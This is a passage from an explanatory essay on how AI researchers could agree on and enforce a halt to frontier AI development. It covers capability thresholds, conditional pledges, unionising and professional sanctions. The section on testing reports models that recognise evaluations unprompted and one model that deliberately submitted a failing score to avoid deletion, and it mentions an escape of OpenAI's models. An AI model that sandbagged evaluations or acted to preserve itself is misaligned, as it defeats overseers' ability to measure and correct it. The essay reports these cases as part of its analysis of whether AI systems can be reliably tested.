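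That date is uncertain. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by five points in a single release, and another jump that size would close most of the remaining gap to 181. Its score is about six points above Epoch's trend line, at the top of the range Epoch predicted for the next record. If Fable 5.2 is an outlier and progress returns to the trend, the best score will reach 181 around October 2027. If AI is already speeding up AI research, that could happen before May. Bogaart and colleagues caution that one score isn't enough to tell which is happening.

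Measurement errors are large compared with a margin of 7 points. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, according to its page on *AI software progress*, but 169 in November. Epoch changed its scoring method that autumn, though this moved scores by only about one point on average. It also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift old scores by a few points, as the website Globaia notes. Three points equal eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points and Claude Opus 5 had 161.6, each with a margin of error of about three points either way. A line at 162 would have forbidden Fable 5 and allowed Opus 5, although their scores differed by less than the margin of error. Researchers would have to agree on a fixed version of the index and on how sure they must be that a model is below the line.

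A company can avoid the index by keeping its best model to itself, since outsiders can't test it. The score is also an imperfect guide to danger. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures ability. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

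### Dangerous abilities

Researchers could instead agree not to build systems with particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a limit would match the danger more closely than a general score would, and people outside the field can understand it. AI companies already test their models for such abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems and covers areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

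A failed test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because success also depends on the instructions and tools that testers give it. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, attack web browsers in a closed test environment. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues warn that better prompting might change that. Such attacks used to require considerable time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models. Models that thousands of people have on their own computers may therefore soon cross a threshold that only the best systems cross today.

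### Automated research and the aim of superintelligence

Barnett counts AI that can greatly speed up AI development as catastrophically dangerous, even if it could do no direct harm, because it could help build a dangerous successor. How fast AI development would accelerate depends on how much software improves with more research effort. Roughly, if doubling the effort more than doubles the quality of the software, each round of progress is faster than the last. Epoch AI reports that current estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

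A moratorium on automating AI research would have to limit the degree of automation, because a ban on all use of AI in that research would stop most work at the leading companies, where models already write much of the code. Researchers could forbid AI agents from choosing and running experiments on frontier models without a person's approval. They would know in advance whether they were about to break this rule. But a person who approved a hundred experiments each morning without reading them would still comply, and outsiders would not see the experiments or the approvals.

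The developer's aim is even easier to know in advance. Researchers know whether they are trying to build superintelligence, and funders can turn down applicants who say they are. But a company could remove "superintelligence" from its mission statement and continue the same training run, because the run also improves its products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, therefore restricts research by its effect. It covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and has an official body decide which research does. A profession that adopted this approach would need a similar body, because individual researchers would disagree about what counts.

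### Why "do not build it" is hard to obey

If the limit is based on a model's abilities, developers don't know when they start a training run whether the model will exceed it. Epoch's 90% forecast range for a record model in mid-November 2026 was almost ten points wide, more than the whole margin in the example above. A developer can probably make a better forecast because it knows its own methods. It can also test the model at intervals during training and stop early. But nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and a model may gain more of them later through fine-tuning or new tools.

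A test can show that a model exceeds the limit only after the model has been built. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a company that deleted a model could hardly prove that no copy remained. In practice, the rule would become a ban on using the model, which is much harder to check. The company would also have already paid for the model, so it would have good reason to interpret the test leniently.

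Test results are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives 80%, up from 72%, possibly for a different measure. Both report that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11%. Testers who read the model's output for signs of suspicion would therefore have missed most cases in which it recognised a test.

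It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model wrote that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct answer to the test, then poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently.

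These studies are mostly about whether a model behaves well. A capability threshold has a different weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly on capability tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported in January that the AI Security Institute had found that models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. IAPS, however, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Even if this is rare, researchers can't treat a low score as proof that a model is below the threshold.

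Training compute is therefore the best threshold for deciding whether to start a training run, and capability tests are better as a second check. Ansari also considers compute thresholds a useful first filter, but insufficient on their own.

### Mirror life

Biologists are trying to set limits on work towards mirror life, which does not exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural organisms use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators have evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria, so mirror bacteria might evade them, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

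In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned of this in *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers" (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). In 2025, participants at the Spirit of Asilomar conference signed a similar text saying that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

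The line for mirror life is much easier to draw than any for AI. An organism either reproduces or it doesn't, and nobody could make a mirror bacterium by accident. Mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, are still permitted. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates their risks as low, and drug developers want them because the body breaks them down slowly.

It also helps that nobody has to give up a product or a job. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons, which governments tried to control only after the United States had used them. They know of no one now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several scientists who used to work toward it now warn against it. The main likely benefit would be a cheaper way of making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make without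 living cells. The work would probably take at least ten years, or less if someone invested $500 million to $1 billion, so funders have time to prevent it by refusing grants. Several American funders have already said they won't pay for it.

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet either, but developers would reach it by improving products that people already pay for. Each improvement brings in money, and no single one looks like the step a moratorium would forbid.

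Even biologists disagree about which steps toward mirror life should be off limits. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell, and a mirror ribosome would bring mirror life much closer. WHO reports that some scientists think research should stop short of making one. Others want mirror ribosomes because they could make useful molecules outside living cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he opposed making them but could accept it if nobody went on to put one into a cell. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may defend a line of research because it is their own.

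There is suspicion on the other side too. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva science diplomacy foundation GESDA, notes that public funders paid for much of the early research, while philanthropies linked to people concerned with existential risk have supported more of the recent warnings. Gérard Escher, a GESDA adviser, argued there for narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules.

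By February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on deliberate attempts to create mirror life. This disappointed Fady, who thought it was a simple request. AI researchers would find a moratorium harder to impose, because nearly any line they could draw would prohibit work like the mirror ribosome, which is a step towards the danger but also useful in itself.

### What researchers could still do

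People could keep using existing models. Barnett would allow this, arguing that today's models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. But developers can make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools and copies of itself, so the moratorium would still have to restrict how developers change the model and the system around it.

Work on narrow systems could continue too. MIRI's draft treaty encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. A model trained only on protein structures clearly qualifies, but a general model fine-tuned for chemistry is harder to classify. The draft also lists "scientific discovery" as a permitted application, and a company could describe a system for automated AI research that way.

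Safety research is the hardest work to classify because much of it makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Anthropic has tested whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Success would help developers control advanced systems, but it would also give them a reason to build those systems. AI agents did most of the work in the experiment, so a ban on automated AI research would have stopped it. However, an exemption for safety would let any company continue automated research by calling it safety research.

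An exemption based on the model would be safer than one based on the researcher's purpose. Anyone could study the safety of models below the compute line, including with methods that might also improve them, but nobody could train a larger model, even for safety research. Some problems may appear only in larger models, however, and researchers could not study those during the halt.

Researchers would also need rules for accidental discoveries. Someone studying why a small model gives false answers might find a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute. Publishing it would let others build systems as capable as the forbidden ones while staying under the compute limit. Under MIRI's draft, governments would set up secure channels for reporting such findings. A profession acting on its own would need a similar channel. Otherwise, the researcher would have to either publish the method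 or hide it from colleagues who could judge the danger.

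## How researchers could commit to stopping together

Even if AI researchers agreed on when to stop, a researcher who stopped alone would give up a salary and barely reduce the danger, because the employer would hand the work to somebody else. People who would gladly stop together therefore keep working. OpenAI is one of the companies in the race, yet its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios.

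In July, Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer a joint slowdown. A promise is little help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because everyone has a reason to break it. But researchers who would stop if enough others did are in an easier situation, which game theorists call an assurance game. Their main obstacle is that nobody knows what the others will do.

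### How a conditional pledge works

A conditional pledge is a promise to stop that binds only once enough other people have made the same promise. Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use it when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. For a halt in research it would work like this:

1. The organisers set the terms: what signers will stop doing, for how long, how many people must sign, and by when.
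2. People sign, but carry on working.
3. If enough people sign before the deadline, they all stop on the same day.
4. If too few sign, the pledges lapse and everyone stays at work.

This removes the risk of stopping alone, but some people may still prefer to let others do the stopping. Suppose a researcher values a joint halt at *B* and would lose *c* by taking part. If the pledge is exactly one signature short, signing brings about the halt, and the researcher gains *B* − *c*. If enough others have signed already, the halt will happen anyway and signing just costs *c*. Let *p* be the chance of being the deciding signer and *q* the chance that the others reach the target by themselves. Signing is worthwhile when

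*p*(*B* − *c*) > *qc*.

A researcher who values the halt ten times as much as what they would give up by stopping, and has a 1% chance of being the deciding signer, should sign as long as *q*, the chance that enough others sign without them, is below 9%. The formula treats people as more selfish than most are, since many would be ashamed to keep working while colleagues stopped. It also leaves out that each extra person who stops may slow the work a little more. Still, it shows why the target is hard to set, because a low target tempts people to leave the sacrifice to others and a high one may be out of reach.

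Others won't sign because they expect the pledge to fail. To address this, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays signers a bonus if the pledge misses its target. A donor could promise each signer $5,000, for example. But some people would then sign for the money, expecting never to have to stop, so the count would overstate how many people were willing to stop.

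### Why small differences decide whether people act

People differ in how many others must act before they will join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) calls this number or proportion a person's threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in.

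For large groups, Granovetter wrote this as

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that everyone willing to act alongside the present number is already doing so.

Granovetter also applied the model to strikes, where he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones because they have more to lose if few others strike. An AI researcher on a work visa probably has a higher threshold than a rich colleague with citizenship for the same reason. His two crowds behave very differently despite having nearly the same preferences, so the fact that AI researchers have not walked out is weak evidence about how many would like to.

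A pledge could get the second crowd past the gap in thresholds that stopped it. That crowd contains two people with a threshold of 2, each of whom would act if the other and the window-breaker did. If these three signed a pledge that took effect at three signatures, they would act together, the person with threshold 3 would join them, and the rest would follow.

Real groups may also be less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. Someone who acts sooner than expected can prompt others to join when the process would otherwise have stalled. But people in Granovetter's crowd can all see who has joined, whereas researchers at rival companies can't see each other's intentions, so someone has to collect and publish them.

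### The pledge proposed in May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed such a scheme in two stages. The idea came partly from the biologists who gave up work on mirror life.

The first stage is a survey that would ask employees at frontier labs whether they would publicly sign some version of a pledge and, if not, what prevents them. The draft pledge commits each signer to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees from each frontier lab sign too. The draft does not specify *K* or *N*.

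Walking away means doing anything except advancing AI capabilities. Signers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or walk out against company policy. They could also come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

If the survey found a version that enough people would accept, the second stage would be a secure website where signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret until the trigger condition was met, then publish them. Until then, it would show a running count for each lab without naming the lab, such as 27 at one and 98 at another. The public could see how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race, and signers could see when the halt was getting close and prepare for it.

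The proposed list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author wasn't sure whether Western researchers would take part if the list left out the two Chinese companies, or how freely Chinese researchers could join if it included them.

The author thought the scheme would be useful even if it never triggered a halt. A promise to stop at personal sacrifice is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. If hardly anyone signed, legislators would have evidence that they can't leave the industry to regulate itself. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a low count could also mean that people were waiting for each other, as in Granovetter's second crowd.

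The author described several practical problems without claiming to have solved them:

- **Verification.** The site must confirm that signers work at a lab without alerting the lab. The author saw no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address.
- **Anonymity.** A leak before the trigger would expose people to their employers while they had no protection from numbers.
- **Dismissal and lost pay.** Companies might fire people who walk out, and some signers couldn't afford months without income.
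- **Visas.** About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some now have permanent residence, but a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor.
- **Pressure in China.** Researchers there have fewer precedents for collective action and could face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner, because respondents' answers could put their jobs at risk. Signers would also need a way to withdraw, especially if they changed employers. The author couldn't run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on.

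The verification problem has partial solutions. AIWI runs an anonymous survey of staff at six Western labs. To screen out impostors, it recruits through known channels, looks for odd patterns in how people fill in the form, and asks questions that only insiders could easily answer. These checks may be enough for a survey, where a few impostors do little harm. A pledge needs firmer proof, because impostors could trigger a halt with too few real signers to sustain it. Encryption might help keep the signers' names secret. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, alerts a lawyer only when enough people have named the same person.

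### The cost of requiring every lab

The proposal requires *N* signers at every lab because people fear that stopping alone would help a competitor. The requirement makes the pledge safer to sign but much less likely to take effect. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of reaching its number, the chance that all seven do is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Organisers could instead require only five or six of the seven labs to reach their number.

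| Chance for each lab | All seven succeed | At least six succeed | At least five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 80% | 21% | 58% | 85% |
| 90% | 48% | 85% | 97% |

The labs' chances of success wouldn't be fully independent. A frightening accident would affect staff at every lab at once, which makes joint success more likely than the table suggests. But the labs are also unlikely to have equal chances. If five of them each had an 80% chance and the two Chinese companies had only 10% each, all seven would succeed about once in 300 attempts.

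A fixed number per lab also doesn't account for differences in lab size. A hundred people might be most of one lab's senior researchers and a small fraction of another's, so a percentage of research staff would be fairer, though harder for outsiders to calculate. For a sense of scale, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) estimates from LinkedIn headcounts that about 4% of staff at the main labs signed the July statement on pacing, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Many of the staff he counted aren't researchers, and the best-known people signed at a much higher rate. But the statement was a request to the government, and signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than spending months away from work.

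### Threats to resign

AI researchers have already threatened to leave en masse. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

The signers' condition was about the board's behaviour, not how many others signed, but a pledge that depended on the number of signers could presumably spread as fast. The signers knew each other, worked for the same employer, had a simple demand and could watch the list grow.

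However, OpenAI's employees had financial and career reasons to sign the 2023 threat to leave. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left. OpenAI had also been arranging a sale that would let employees cash in shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have put that money at risk. An employee who pledged to stop frontier work would risk the same kind of wealth, with no rival offering to make up the loss. The 2023 threat was also meant to let the company continue its work under the leader its staff preferred.

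*What if AI safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong post, describes a pact in which employees publicly agree to resign if their company crosses stated red lines, such as breaking a specific safety commitment. A third party could keep the names confidential, tell the employer how many people had signed, and perhaps rule on whether the company had crossed a line.

Such a pact needs no cooperation between rival labs, which makes it easier to start than the May pledge. But the wording would be very hard to get right. A threat to resign over a minor red line wouldn't be believable, because nobody would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares (which employees receive only if they stay) over a small infraction. A company might cross a serious one only when it was too late to matter. The author also expected employers to look for ways to continue without technically crossing any line.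 People who resign also lose their influence over the company, whereas people who pause can come back.

### Organising at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone further in organising than staff at any other frontier lab, mainly over military work. By spring 2025, about 300 staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU).

Employee petitions against military uses of AI succeeded at Google in 2018 but failed there in 2026. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, and that Google then let the contract lapse. In February 2026, according to *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), more than 200 people at the two companies backed Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI to be used for domestic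 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Later, more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to refuse a classified Pentagon deal, and over 100 DeepMind staff sent their own internal letter. The Next Web reports that Google signed the deal anyway.

DeepMind staff then turned to unions. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% voted to seek recognition, though only existing union members voted. Their demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Fortune (2026), campaigners also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. A research strike is close to what a moratorium would require, since people would stop a defined kind of work while keeping their jobs.

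Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to allow a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU officer saying management had treated the matter as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

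By December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that they hoped more than half would vote. The employees have leverage because they are hard to replace, and DeepMind worries enough about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the military contracts, told Steinhorn that the labs could not withstand strikes, but added that she wasn't saying one was close.

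Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which forbade researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among staff over these limits. Google is now looking to amend the contracts. Such clauses make a joint commitment harder, because researchers can't find out how many colleagues share their worries if everyone is afraid to voice them.

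It is unclear how far this campaign could serve as a model for halting frontier AI. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers worry more about existential risk than about military contracts, and thought this worry might start a union movement in the United States. Ordinary workplace concerns seem to attract more supporters, though. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reports nearly eight times as many signatures as the letter against the Pentagon deal received.

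### What labour law protects

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. A company can't lawfully fire a group of researchers for walking out over pay or unsafe offices. A walkout to protect the public from a future AI system is much less certain to be protected, because the law covers people's interests as employees. Companies also have no duty to bargain over business strategy. Their duty covers wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", and *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that including AI safety in that phrase would be "a bit of a push".

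The Act does not protect supervisors. That may exclude people who lead research teams, although a commenter on the post pointed out that the test is whether someone can hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgement. Even protected strikers can lose their jobs. Since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, employers have been free to hire permanent replacements during a strike over economic demands, and the replaced strikers only have priority for later vacancies. Those striking over an employer's unfair labour practice can get their jobs back.

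American law also generally doesn't protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work and draw their pay but refuse some of their tasks. This is a problem for the May proposal. Employers may find it easiest to punish researchers who honour the pledge by coming to work and doing only safety research, even though this sounds like the mildest option. Unpaid leave with the employer's consent would be safest.

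In Britain, dismissing someone for joining a strike that a union has organised lawfully is unfair in law. For the strike to be lawful, the union must hold a ballot and give notice, and the dispute must be with the strikers' own employer and mainly about matters such as their terms or duties. People who walk out without a union's backing have much weaker protection, and strikes in support of another company's workers are unlawful. A pledge triggered by signatures at seven companies would fit these rules badly, unless each company's staff had a dispute with their own management.

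Steinhorn reports that, according to DeepMind's lawyers, union recognition would let staff bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which technologies they work on. The company has a point, because the statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. But a recognised union could organise ballots and help staff find out what their colleagues think. Recruiting has also become easier, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of entry.

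Contracts could provide some of the missing protections. Commenters on the LessWrong post listed protections that unions elsewhere have negotiated, including dismissal only for just cause, help with immigration, and shares that keep vesting during a strike. The policy writer Matt Bruenig persuaded the post's author that a union was more feasible than the post suggests. Charities could also sponsor visas for researchers who resign, because charities are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas. But they would have to give these researchers real work, and might need to hire dozens of them at once at high salaries.

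### What researchers say they would support

Surveys measure researchers' worry about AI better than their willingness to stop developing it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert who agrees with that could still oppose any halt, or support one without intending to join it.

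Surveys have found different levels of support for a halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a survey in which most researchers either opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until people could fully control it, or thought a halt could not be enforced. This was apparently the survey of 475 people that AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, ran for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% did corporate research, and about a fifth were students. By contrast, the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 found a majority in favor of slowing or stopping.

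Opinion may have shifted in between, because the escape of OpenAI's models and the rapid automation of research happened in 2026. But slowing down is also a milder proposal than halting. The earlier majority included both people who didn't want a halt and people who thought it wouldn't work, and some of the second group might sign a pledge that convinced them it could.

None of these surveys asked frontier lab employees whether they would stop their own work for a set number of months if a set number of colleagues did the same, which is the choice they would have faced under the May proposal. Their answers would depend on the details, so a useful survey would include several versions of the pause, with different lengths, targets and guarantees of pay. It should also ask people how many of their colleagues they think would agree. If the guesses were much lower than the true figure, publishing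 the result might lower some people's thresholds.

### Why worried researchers stay

Many researchers think that their own employer is more careful than its rivals, and that leaving would hand the lead to worse people. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the same worry for whole companies. Its author concedes that closing one company probably wouldn't solve the coordination problem, but thinks it would be better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research. The companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down, and the author sees no reason why that would change later. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that one departure would do any good. A conditional pledge addresses the worry about rivals more directly, because nobody stops until people at the rival labs have promised to stop too.

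Others stay because they want influence. Someone inside a lab can improve its safety work, argue with management and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. But when the people who know the technology best keep building it, the public may infer that things are under control, as noted in the May proposal. Researchers who stop temporarily give up less influence than those who resign, because they may return to the same jobs after a few months' leave if the company takes them back.

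Some researchers don't share the premise. They may believe that their own work isn't dangerous, or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks. Some think a pause would only let computing power accumulate and make progress more sudden once the pause ended. These researchers won't join any pledge, and organisers shouldn't count them as silent supporters.

Money is another obstacle, because unvested shares are designed to keep people from leaving. One reader of the union post concluded that these shares make organising lab staff much less promising. A strike fund could replace some lost salary, but hardly millions of dollars in shares. Researchers who are already rich could afford to go first, and their names would carry more weight.

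All of these approaches get harder with time. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. A pledge has the same problem, because a walkout would do less damage to a company with good enough automated researchers.

Even if the count reached its target, the signers would still have to keep their word, and no court is likely to make them. Suppose 100 people at a lab sign and 25 come to work anyway. Those who were willing to stop only if 90 others did see just 74 and go back. That leaves fewer people stopped, so others go back too, which is Granovetter's process in reverse. The May proposal would publish the names on the day of the trigger, so everyone could at least see who broke the promise. How much that deters people depends on how their colleagues respond.

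## How a profession punishes members who break its rules

Colleagues can treat someone who breaks a professional norm as unfit for posts, certification, funding, publication or collaboration, which amounts to disqualification from the profession. Each penalty comes from a particular institution and only hurts people who need what that institution provides.

| Penalty | Who imposes it in other fields | Does anyone hold this power in AI? |
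|---|---|---|
| Loss of a licence or certificate | Medical boards | No, because AI researchers need neither |
| Loss of funding | Public agencies and charities | Yes over academics, hardly at all over companies |
| Refusal of papers | Journals and conferences | Yes, but companies can do without publishing |
| Loss of a post | Universities and hospitals | Mainly the companies that want the work done |
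| Refusal to collaborate | Any researcher | Yes |
| Loss of honours or membership | Learned societies and prize committees | Yes |
| Refusal of tools and materials | Patent holders and suppliers | Yes: chip makers, cloud companies and model developers |

Some of the existing powers to punish AI researchers are weak. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, can expel members who violate its code of ethics, but they could keep their jobs. A university department that shunned a frontier AI company might also lose more than the company would, because academics depend on AI companies for computing power, research gifts and jobs for their students.

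### Anaesthesiologists and executions

Clarke explains in *Doctors Who Participate in Executions Not Disciplined for Ethical Violations* that the American Medical Association (AMA) has held since 1980 that doctors violate medical ethics if they take part in executions. Its definition of taking part includes advising the people who give the injection. But doctors don't have to belong to the AMA, and its harshest penalty is expulsion.

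The American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anaesthesiologists, went further. Since 15 February 2010, its rules have allowed it to revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection (*Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment*, 2014). Most hospitals require the certificate, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW VOICES*, so losing it could end a career.

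The board took no position on the death penalty, since its members disagree about it. It wanted patients to "never confuse the death chamber with the operating room". An anaesthesiologist who supports capital punishment can accept that reasoning as easily as one who opposes it. A norm for AI would need a similar basis. Researchers who disagree about the chance of extinction might still agree that nobody should train a system they can't control.

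The states changed little. No state medical board, the body that licenses doctors, was considering penalties of its own, American Medical News (2010) reported, and only seven of the 35 states with the death penalty had adopted the AMA's ethics policy. About half of the 35 required a doctor at executions, according to Becker's ASC. North Carolina's medical board had already threatened doctors with discipline, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board couldn't punish them for attending executions that the law required them to attend. California's new guidelines in 2010 still recommended that a doctor be present. Ohio and Washington had switched from three drugs to one, which is simpler to give, although Ohio did so before the anaesthesiologists' rule existed.

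Executions fell for a while after the rule began, continuing a decline that had started at the end of the 1990s. States executed 46 people in 2010, the year the rule began, according to Briefly's *US Executions May Reach Their Highest Rate Since 2010* (2025). Amnesty International counted 25 executions in 2024 and 47 in 2025.

Both the fall and the rise seem to have other causes. *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) reports that juries now hand down fewer than 25 death sentences a year, compared with well over 100 in the 2000s. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025, after its governor signed death warrants unusually fast. Robin Maher of the Death Penalty Information Center attributed the national increase to the Trump administration's enthusiasm and to state officials who went along with it.

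The board was trying to keep its own members out of the death chamber, not to end executions, so it would be unfair to call the rule a failure on these grounds. It is hard to tell whether the rule achieved that aim. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) quoted two ethicists who could find no doctor who had lost the ability to practise, or membership of a professional body, for taking part. Anaesthesiologists may be obeying the rule, or they may be breaking it without being found out, since many states keep the names of execution staff secret.

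A state also needs very few people for an execution, and they can be less skilled. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that Christa Pike survived two doses of a lethal drug in Tennessee in September 2026, and that staff in Texas struggled to find a vein in a 70-year-old prisoner that November. Neither case proves that a specialist was missing, but states have been willing to keep carrying out executions even when they do them badly. A company can't build a frontier model with a few less skilled people. It needs many specialists at once, so a penalty that kept most of them away would hinder the company more than it would hinder a state.

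### Martin Cline's grants

Funders punished Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for breaking the rules on recombinant DNA that followed Asilomar. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's committee on human research for permission. Four outside experts all judged the experiment premature, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for the US bioethics commission.

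Cline treated two patients before UCLA's committee had ruled on his proposal. He treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel on 10 July 1980 and a 16-year-old girl in Italy a few days later. The committee rejected the proposal the day after he finished in Italy. He had also promised the Israeli hospital not to use recombinant DNA, but used it because he thought it was more likely to work.

Rumours spread among blood specialists. John Fletcher, an ethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), phoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. The NIH then wrote to UCLA, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of his division while it investigated. He later resigned the post.

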